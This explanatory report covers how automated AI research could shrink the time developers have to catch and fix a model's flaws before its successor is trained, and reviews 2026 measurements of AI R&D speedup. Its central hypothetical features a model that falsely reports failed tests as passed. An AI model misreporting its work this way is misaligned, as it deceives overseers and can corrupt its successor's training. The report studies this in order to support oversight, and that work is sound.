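# How fast automated AI research could shrink the time available to fix mistakes

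## The time between a flawed model and its successor

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, in generations. For most of the field's history, people did nearly all the work of developing each new generation. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and they increasingly run experiments and suggest new ones. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the coding, experiments and judgement that go into building better AI systems.

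Every generation of AI models has faults, and developers find some of them only after release. If automated research speeds up progress, the next generation will arrive sooner, and developers will have less time to find and fix a fault before they train the successor. The faulty model may also be helping to build that successor. Whether developers have enough time depends on how long people take to correct a mistake compared with the interval between models.

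### The life of a frontier model

Work on a model begins with research and preparation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how the company uses its own models, divides model building into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research covers choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Researchers try most ideas on small models first because a full-sized trial costs too much, while engineers collect and filter the data the large model will learn from.

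In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what follows in an enormous body of text and other data. The training software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. Once a run has started, changing its code or data can mean throwing away weeks of expensive computation.

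Post-training turns the result into something people can use. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, an automatic test or another AI model.

The company usually deploys the model internally next, using it for its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) calls internal deployment "a key source of benefits and risks". It often starts long before the public sees anything. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., *Risk Reporting for Developers'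 Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Internal models often have access that customers' copies lack, including to training infrastructure, safety tests and private code. Outsiders see little of this, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) describes external oversight of it as limited.

Release is a separate decision, and some models may never be released. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally. In November 2026 the company paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause on release does not by itself stop a company's own staff from using a model. Counting the time available from release day would therefore leave out weeks or months in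 which a flawed model was already in use.

In the remaining stage, the company uses the model to help build the next one, and this overlaps with the two stages before it. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better model in its research "almost immediately", whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. The model can write training code for its successor, generate training examples (synthetic data), build practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and grade the successor's attempts at them.

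In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Amodei treats it as a spectrum. At one end are chores that companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and that successor would do likewise. In its June account, Anthropic uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". The problem of correcting mistakes in time starts well before that point, because a model that only writes code and grades answers can already affect the next one.

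### A model that overstates its test results

Suppose a company's new model, A, writes software and runs tests on it. When a few tests fail, A sometimes reports that every test passed. This example is plausible, because Chan and colleagues list among the weaknesses of today's AI systems that these systems misrepresent their own work. The company is also preparing A's successor, B.

The *correction interval* is the time from a flawed model's first use, inside or outside the company, to the start of its successor's training. For model A, the interval runs from the day staff first give it real work to the day training begins on its successor, model B.

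The *correction time* is the time needed to find a flaw, explain it, fix it, check the fix and decide to act. To find model A's flaw, someone has to compare a report with the raw test log and notice that they disagree. This can take a while, because people read the report so that they don't have to read the log. To explain the flaw, they have to work out where the habit came from. Perhaps a grader in post-training saw only A's summaries, so claiming success scored as well as achieving it. The fix might be a grader that reads the logs, followed by another round of training.

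Checking the fix is hard because engineers need tasks whose true results they already know, and they must confirm that A has stopped overstating altogether rather than switched to overstatements that the new grader misses. Someone with authority then has to decide whether to restrict A, redo some of its work, or perhaps postpone B. Such a decision costs money, and people may argue over it.

In the timeline below, the correction time fits inside the correction interval. All the dates are invented.

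| Date | Days since first use | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Staff start using A |
| 4 March | 3 | A writes its first code for B's training |
| 31 March | 30 | An engineer finds the flaw |
| 20 April | 50 | The team explains it |
| 15 May | 75 | The team has a fix |
| 30 May | 90 | Checks on the fix are complete |
| 9 June | 100 | Managers decide what to do |
| 1 July | 122 | B's pretraining starts |

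The correction interval is 122 days and the correction time is 100, which leaves 22 days to spare. If faster research lets the company start B on 1 June, the interval drops to 92 days while the correction time stays at 100. When the run begins, the team has checked its fix, but managers have not yet decided what to do with it.

A company can shorten the correction interval by looking for flaws earlier. If tests during post-training had exposed the overstated results, A's developers could have corrected them before anyone relied on the model, and the correction interval would never have begun.

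Companies also make successors by giving an existing model more post-training, with no new pretraining run. The successor's training then starts when that post-training starts, which may be weeks after the flawed model's first use. A company that updates its models this way has many short correction intervals between the long ones.

### The start of training and the first contribution

Two dates in the timeline matter: the start of B's training and 4 March, when A first contributes to B. By the time the engineer finds the flaw, A has been working on B for 27 days. Some of the code it wrote in that time may have failed tests that A reported as passed.

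Fixing A does not repair that code, so the team also has to trace what A contributed, rerun the tests and discard whatever fails. The 100 days in the table do not include this work. A company may still finish before 1 July if it keeps good records of which model wrote what. Without those records, it may be unable to tell A's work from everybody else's.

Missing each date has a different consequence. After the first contribution, the company has to clean up as well as make the repair. After training starts, it has to choose between stopping an expensive run and continuing in the hope of correcting B in post-training.

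The time available to correct A depends on what A does for B as well as on when B's training starts, because A's first contribution can also come after that start. If A writes no code or data for B and serves only as a grader in B's post-training, pretraining might run for months before A has any influence. A company that corrects A during those months is in time, even though the correction interval as defined has closed.

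In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training that month, during which it may not use a new model to improve later models' capabilities, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

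Delaying a model's training lets existing models keep contributing in the meantime, while a waiting period delays the new model's contributions without necessarily changing its training date. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, therefore models the two measures separately in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. In the invented timeline, a 14-day wait from 1 March would delay A's first contribution until 15 March, still before anyone has found the flaw.

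### Counting in days and counting in capability

The correction interval has so far been measured in days, which suits the human side of the problem because engineers reading logs and managers weighing a delay work in calendar time. The interval can also be measured by how much more capable the successor, B, is than the flawed model, A. This matters because a correction that works on A may not work on a much stronger B. Tests that caught A overstating its results may be too easy to reveal anything about B, and B may have access to systems that nobody would have trusted A with.

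The interval between models can be measured in days or in capability gained, and the two can change separately. If capabilities improve twice as fast and the company still leaves 122 days between models, each successor is twice as large a step up in capability. The company then has as much time as before to deal with a bigger change. If it instead trains successors twice as often, the interval falls to 61 days and the capability gained per model stays the same. This leaves less time, but experience with the last model is a better guide to the next one than it would be with the larger step.

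Anthropic's models gave an example in early 2026 of calendar time and capability progress diverging. The company released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview two months later. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis, compares them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from models' results on many tests. The gain was about eight points, which had previously taken roughly six months. The scores are estimates read by eye from a graph, and another calculation in the same post puts the gain at 8.6 months of earlier progress, so the size of the mismatch is uncertain. The time between the models is also uncertain, because Anthropic's staff had an early Mythos Preview only 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out and appear to have been using Opus 4.6 itself before its release.

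How one counts the time between models affects how one writes a rule about it. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes two versions of a "deployment lag". The first lets a company use only models that are at least a certain number of months old for AI research. The second lets it use new models if they are no more capable than the ones it had trained that many months ago. A newly trained small model would break the first rule but could satisfy the second. The paper also describes a "freeze", which sets a capability ceiling that does not depend on dates.

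### What makes the interval shrink

*Effective compute* is a common measure of capability gained. It is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If researchers find a method that reaches the same capability with half the calculation, a company that adopts it doubles its effective compute while running the same chips for the same time.

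Finding such methods is *software progress*, which means improving algorithms, data and training methods to get more capability from the same compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes it as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers supply the ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. A shortage of either limits how useful the other is, so a hundred good ideas do little for a company with no spare chips to test them.

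AI contributes to this process mainly by helping researchers do their part of the work. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. A labour uplift of three means a researcher gets through three days' work in one. It does not mean that models improve three times as fast, because experiments still have to run and people still have to review the output. Anthropic found that as its models wrote more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that doubling the overall speed of AI progress would take far less labour uplift than Anthropic has estimated.

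That overall speed is the *pace of progress*, meaning how fast model capabilities improve as a multiple of a stated earlier rate. It affects the correction interval more directly than labour uplift does, but it is easy to misread if the earlier rate is not stated. The research organisation METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI already speeds up the company's research. METR compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But progress had already sped up around April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The same models would show a higher pace if compared with the years before that date, but the number of days available to fix them would be the same.

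## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research today

Estimates published in 2026 of how much AI speeds up software and research work range from 1.04 times to about 12 times. Much of the spread arises because some people count lines of code, others time programmers at work, and others ask staff how much more they get done. METR's assessment of Anthropic focuses mainly on the pace of progress, and the other measures help show what AI contributes to it.

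### Lines of code

Anthropic counts the lines of code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Elsewhere in its account, Anthropic uses a baseline of 2021–2025, which includes the first year of the rise. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Most of the growth is recent. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues disagree with, puts output per person at 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter.

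A company can count lines of code automatically, without relying on anyone's memory or guesses. But lines of code vary in value, and Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they had AI as on tasks where they didn't. If AI has inflated Anthropic's line count by a factor of 1.83, near the middle of that range, the eightfold rise becomes a rise of about 4.4 times. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much of the growth during 2026, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

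People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Some of this extra work is useful. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have been done, so it did not save anyone four years.

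Even a perfect measure of code output would cover only part of research. Kwa estimates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, producing eight times as much code makes them about 2.8 times as productive. After allowing for padding and low-value code, Kwa lowers the estimate to roughly 2.5 times.

### What staff report

Surveys can cover all of a person's work, including the parts that don't show up in a codebase. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the optional extra work that inflates the code count. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

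Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the speedup estimated in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a speedup of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

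Taken literally, a twelvefold labour uplift is a very large claim. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to putting a researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, so that they think, read and talk ten times faster as well as type faster. Hiring nine more people would not have the same effect, since they would have to coordinate. Redwood Research applies a similar test to the earlier figure, asking whether Anthropic would give up all its AI help in exchange for staff who got four hours of work out of every hour, including in meetings. It called a true fourfold uplift of that kind "very unlikely". Poll respondents may have meant something narrower, such as how much sooner they finish the task at hand.

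Estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey of engineers and researchers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value when people spend the time saved on less important things. Respondents put the increase in value at 2 times for March 2026 and, looking back, at 1.3 times for March 2025.

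Another reason for caution is that people have misjudged how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It also criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the report's staff survey, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

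Self-reports are more useful for tracking change than for measuring absolute levels. If staff always overestimate by the same proportion, every number is too high, but the direction of the trend is still correct. Lifland and colleagues rely on a version of this argument, which holds only while the bias stays steady. The jump from 4 to 12 is weaker evidence of change because it compares a poll of 130 people with informal reports.

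### Timing developers with and without AI

A controlled trial doesn't rely on people to judge their own speed. METR took experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned their tasks to be done with or without AI. Between February and June 2025, the tasks took about 20% longer with AI. Developers have since replaced those tools several times, and METR's later data suggest that AI speeds developers up.

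In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with more developers and newer tools. It found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, in the range that Lifland and colleagues cite. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data had become unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who did join sometimes withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains.

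This lowers the measured speed-up. For example, a developer might have ten jobs, two of which an AI agent could finish in a tenth of the usual time. A coin toss might force the developer to do those two without AI, so the developer leaves them out of the study. METR then measures the speed-up on only the other eight.

Becker and colleagues describe two more problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who volunteered. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours per task hard to interpret. A person who completes four two-hour tasks at the same time saves a lot of time, but each task still takes two hours.

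METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data showed, so the range of 1.04 to 1.2 is best treated as a rough lower bound for open-source developers in late 2025 and early 2026. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *Timelines Update*, uses 1.04 roughly as a lower bound and estimates a 2x speed-up in coding as of August 2026. The trial provides little evidence about Anthropic's researchers in autumn 2026, who had stronger models and a different job.

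The method has also become harder to use as AI has improved, because the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it. METR is redesigning its studies and exploring alternatives, such as using software to analyse transcripts of coding agents' work.

### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers have to decide which experiments to run as well as write the code for them, and a poor choice wastes time on scarce chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they code, using eight open-ended problems typical of work at frontier AI companies. In each run, the model under test designs an experiment, a second AI agent writes the code and reports the results, and the first model decides what to try next. Every model gets the same coding agent, so its own coding skill gives it no advantage. The run ends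 after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

Twenty-four human experts attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the best attempt on each problem as the standard. They score a model by how much experimental compute it needs to match that attempt, so a model that needs half as much as the expert scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the 20 models they tested, scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

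The uncertainty is large because there are only eight problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The human standard is the best of about three people per problem, so a leading company's strongest specialist on a given question might do better.

The trend depends heavily on how the runs are scored. Measured by compute saved, the best models' advantage doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. When Jaffe and Sherburn measured the advantage by the final result that models reach, they found that it doubled every 14.6 months both before and after that date. Both findings can be true if progress slows late in a run, since a slightly better final result may then correspond to a great deal of saved compute. Compute saved is the relevant measure for a company short of chips, while the final result better shows whether models now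 find much better answers.

TasteVal also assigns a problem to every researcher, human or AI. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but their benchmark does not test it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of the measures so far shows how much faster the resulting models improve. METR tried to find out from inside Anthropic, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main details. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them its own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz.

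METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Donations fund METR, according to Chan and Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was highly uncertain about this estimate and said that a pace closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not be surprising.

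The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, which examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes how this method uses test results to estimate each test's difficulty and each model's ability on a single scale, so a model does not have to take every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so AECI scores and Epoch AI's published scores are not directly comparable.

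To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time and fits a line with one bend in it. The acceleration is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval reflects the scatter in the data under one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

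One such choice is which models to include. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single leap with an ordinary pace before and after it, as outsiders could when they looked only at the models Anthropic had released. He also notes that adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The forum commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to allow for both a leap at Mythos and a faster pace. This version also fitted the points well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

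The estimate drops further, to 1.4, when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is measurement error. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests than Anthropic does, in which case the wider comparison is misleading. There is not enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right.

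Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same document was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it still called a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. These small differences matter because Anthropic uses a doubling as a warning threshold, which its July models may already have crossed, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

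### AI's share of the acceleration

Anthropic's pace might also have risen because it bought more chips, hired more people or adopted a better training method. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading of that estimate is that the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI added the other 0.8.

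The 80% refers to what keeps the pace high now. METR thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. Cotra makes the same distinction and adds that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing today's high pace mostly to AI.

Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure because research compute has grown along with the number of ideas. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. Once Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share falls below half. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, the resulting progress could be credited to either AI or the chips. The choice affects predictions about what would slow progress down, and Tadepalli concludes that limits on research compute would slow it more than METR's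 figure suggests.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggesting that Anthropic was perhaps just late to a one-off improvement that OpenAI had already made. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because the agents were not good enough then. Anthropic's models did not speed up in the same way until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

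This fits METR's view that something other than AI assistance helped to start the acceleration. It is harder to reconcile with METR's account of what sustains the acceleration, but METR based that account largely on evidence that isn't public. A further speed-up at Anthropic during 2027, with no new training method to explain it, would count against nostalgebraist's suggestion.

METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks in research. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of which important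 evidence it could and could not discuss.

Those terms make the assessment more credible than a company's own announcement, but they don't let outsiders check the 80%. That figure is based mostly on METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 1.9 is easier to check because it is based on a published chart, which others have already replotted and debated.

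### Tasks with clear answers

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, in which the goal is clear and someone can check the result. Most benchmarks use such tasks because they are easy to score. They are also the easiest to train on, since reinforcement learning needs a grader, so models may improve faster on them than on the rest of research.

Anthropic's tests show that AI models have become much better at meeting a goal someone else sets. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

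AI models have done less well on research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' preferences between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance and an estimated 77% or so for human researchers. The study used only 92 pairs, and agreeing with experts is not the same as being right. But the gap is concerning because, if AI speeds up building models more than it speeds up deciding how to make them safe, the correction interval could shrink faster than the correction time.

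Anthropic has some evidence that models' judgement is improving too. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice, and asked models what they would have done next. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested something better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic deliberately selected poor human choices, this does not mean that models generally choose better than researchers. The comparisons also relied on another Claude model as the judge.

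Anthropic argues that big new ideas in AI research arrive years apart, and that in between, people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, doing well-specified tasks faster would speed up research considerably. If progress depends more on choosing the right problem, METR's index could overstate how quickly research as a whole is speeding up.

The tests are also becoming less useful. According to METR's *Progress Report*, its longest set of software tasks was nearly too easy for the best models by early 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

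### Records that companies could keep

Some of these disputes would be easier to settle with records that companies already have or could collect. Researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, and the University of Oxford have proposed fourteen indicators, which Clark summarises in *Import AI 448*. The indicators include staff surveys and tests of AI on research tasks, both alone and against human teams. Others cover how a company's researchers spend their time, how many researchers it employs, how it divides its compute and what it permits its AI systems to do.

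A record of how Anthropic divided its compute over time would help test Tadepalli's claim. Knowing how much of their day researchers still spend coding would narrow Kwa's estimate, because eight times as much code implies a different speedup if coding now fills nearly the whole day than if it takes up a sixth of it.

The proposal would also have companies track oversight, including how many bugs reach finished products despite human checks, how well people can supervise AI systems that do research, and how often those systems work against their developers' goals. Productivity figures are not enough to tell whether flaws are being corrected, since a company could double its output while missing twice as many mistakes. The researchers want governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals, which would partly address Anthropic's worry about helping competitors.

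### Which figure to use

| Measure | Result | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer at Anthropic | 8x | Seeing how far AI has taken over coding |
| Anthropic staff estimates | about 4x, later about 12x | Following changes in labour uplift |
| METR's second developer trial | 1.04x to 1.2x | A rough lower bound for open-source coding at the time |
| TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3x | Estimating compute saved by better experiments |
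| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9x | Estimating Anthropic's pace of progress |

The figures of 1.2x, 2x and 12x can all be roughly right, because they measure different things. The 1.2x figure is for how quickly open-source developers finished tasks with tools from late 2025 and early 2026, in a study that lost many of the people and tasks AI helped most. The 12x figure is for how much more productive Anthropic's staff felt with unreleased models, most of a year later. Only the 2x figure measures how fast models improve. A large labour uplift raises the pace of progress by much less, because experiments still have to run. Cotra estimates, with wide uncertainty, that doubling the pace at Anthropic would now take a labour uplift of around 10x.

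The numbers are compatible, but that doesn't make them correct. If more of the acceleration came from compute than METR believes, the 12x could be badly inflated and the 2x could still hold.

The best starting point for estimating the correction interval is a speedup of 1.9x, with a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across methods. In the invented timeline for models A and B, a 1.9x speedup would cut the interval from 122 days to 64 if the step in capability between models stayed the same. The staff's 12x figure is for the speed of the researchers, not the whole company, so dividing by it would wrongly cut the interval to 10 days.

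## Converting faster research work into faster AI progress

How much a labour uplift speeds up AI progress depends on how much of that progress comes from research labour and how much from chips. The calculation is easiest to follow backwards, starting with a doubled pace of progress and working out the labour uplift needed to produce it.

### How much faster software has to improve

Effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Suppose a company's training compute and software efficiency each double twice a year. Its effective compute then doubles four times a year. To raise that to eight doublings a year while training compute still doubles only twice, software efficiency has to double six times a year, three times as often as before.

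The same reasoning works for any split. Let c be the share of normal growth that comes from training compute, and assume that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If software progress becomes s times as fast, overall progress becomes x times as fast, where x = c + (1 − c)s. Solving for s gives s = (x − c)/(1 − c). To double the overall pace, software progress must become 2.5 times as fast when c is one third and 3 times as fast when c is one half.

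The assumption about training compute seems safe for Anthropic, because METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the company's acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The value of c is less certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects published growth rates. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, while estimates of software progress include factors of 3, 3.5 and 10 a year. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, these software estimates imply c values of 0.58, 0.55 and 0.40, respectively. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a central value equivalent to 0.54, with a range from 0.29 to 0.69. Over that range, doubling the pace of progress requires software to improve 2.4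 to 4.2 times as fast.

The doubled pace also has to be converted into growth in effective compute, because METR measured it in points on a capability index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the public version of the index rises by about 4.5 points each time effective compute doubles. The relationship has been roughly linear over many orders of magnitude. If that continues, an index rising twice as fast means effective compute is doubling twice as often.

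### How much faster researchers have to work

Software progress needs research labour and experiment compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. Economists often describe joint inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. With equal weights, the formula is:

pace of software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

Doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace of software progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by the square root of two, or about 1.4 times. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, the labour uplift a company needs is the square of the software speed-up. Software progress that is 2.5 times as fast requires a labour uplift of about 6, and progress that is 3 times as fast requires 9.

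Cotra applies this method to METR's finding of a doubled pace, which implies that software is improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times because both the size of the speed-up and AI's contribution to it are uncertain. Squaring that range gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

Equal weights are a simplification, and the answer depends heavily on the weights chosen. The table shows the labour uplift needed to double the overall pace with other weights.

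| Weight on labour | c = one third | c = one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7x | 4.8x |
| 0.55 | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.5 | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.3 | 21x | 39x |

Redwood Research prefers a weight of 0.55 and a c of one third, which gives 5.3x, but also finds weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. It estimates that the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8x and that a statement by Anthropic in April 2026 implies roughly 40x. Anthropic has not published its method, but a low weight on labour would be enough to produce such a figure, as the bottom right of the table shows.

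Company budgets can help estimate the weights. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a company that spends efficiently divides its money between inputs in proportion to their weights. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a weight of one third, the labour uplift needed would be the cube of the speedup in AI progress instead of the square, or 16x or 27x. But that estimate dates from 2024, before companies spent much on running AI agents for their own research.

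The formula can also convert a given uplift into a rate of progress. With equal weights, the 12x uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report would make software progress about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. In the invented timeline for models A and B, the correction interval would shrink from 122 days to 46 to 55 days.

Inferring labour uplift from the measured pace of AI progress magnifies any error in the measurement. METR's estimates of the pace ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method, which corresponds to labour uplifts from 1.3x to 23x. So even if the measured pace is a reasonable indication of how fast models are improving, it is a poor guide to how fast researchers are working.

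### Why the figure rises to about ten

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies kept software improving at a steady rate by hiring more people and buying more chips. When software improves faster, the difficulty rises faster too, but Cotra assumes the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep growing to make up the difference, just to hold progress at its new pace.

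A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They assume that research effort and software efficiency both triple each year. Both therefore double about every seven and a half months, so each doubling of efficiency makes the next one take about twice the effort.

Now suppose AI makes software progress twice as fast, which at first takes a labour uplift of 4x. After seven and a half months, software efficiency has doubled twice instead of once. Because of the extra doubling, research effort must double again to maintain that pace. With equal weights, that takes four times the labour, so the required uplift rises from 4x to 16x.

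The uplift needed rises less if research yields more. Near the top of Tadepalli's range, where each doubling of research effort produces about 2.5 doublings of efficiency, the uplift needed would reach only about 7x. Cotra settles on around 10x.

That is close to the 12x that staff report, but the match depends on which value in the range one starts from. If software progress had been three times as fast for the same seven and a half months, the calculation that gave 16x would give 144x. Nobody at Anthropic reports a figure near that. Either software progress has sped up less, or difficulty rises more slowly than in this example, or something besides labour has helped.

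### When faster coding runs into everything else

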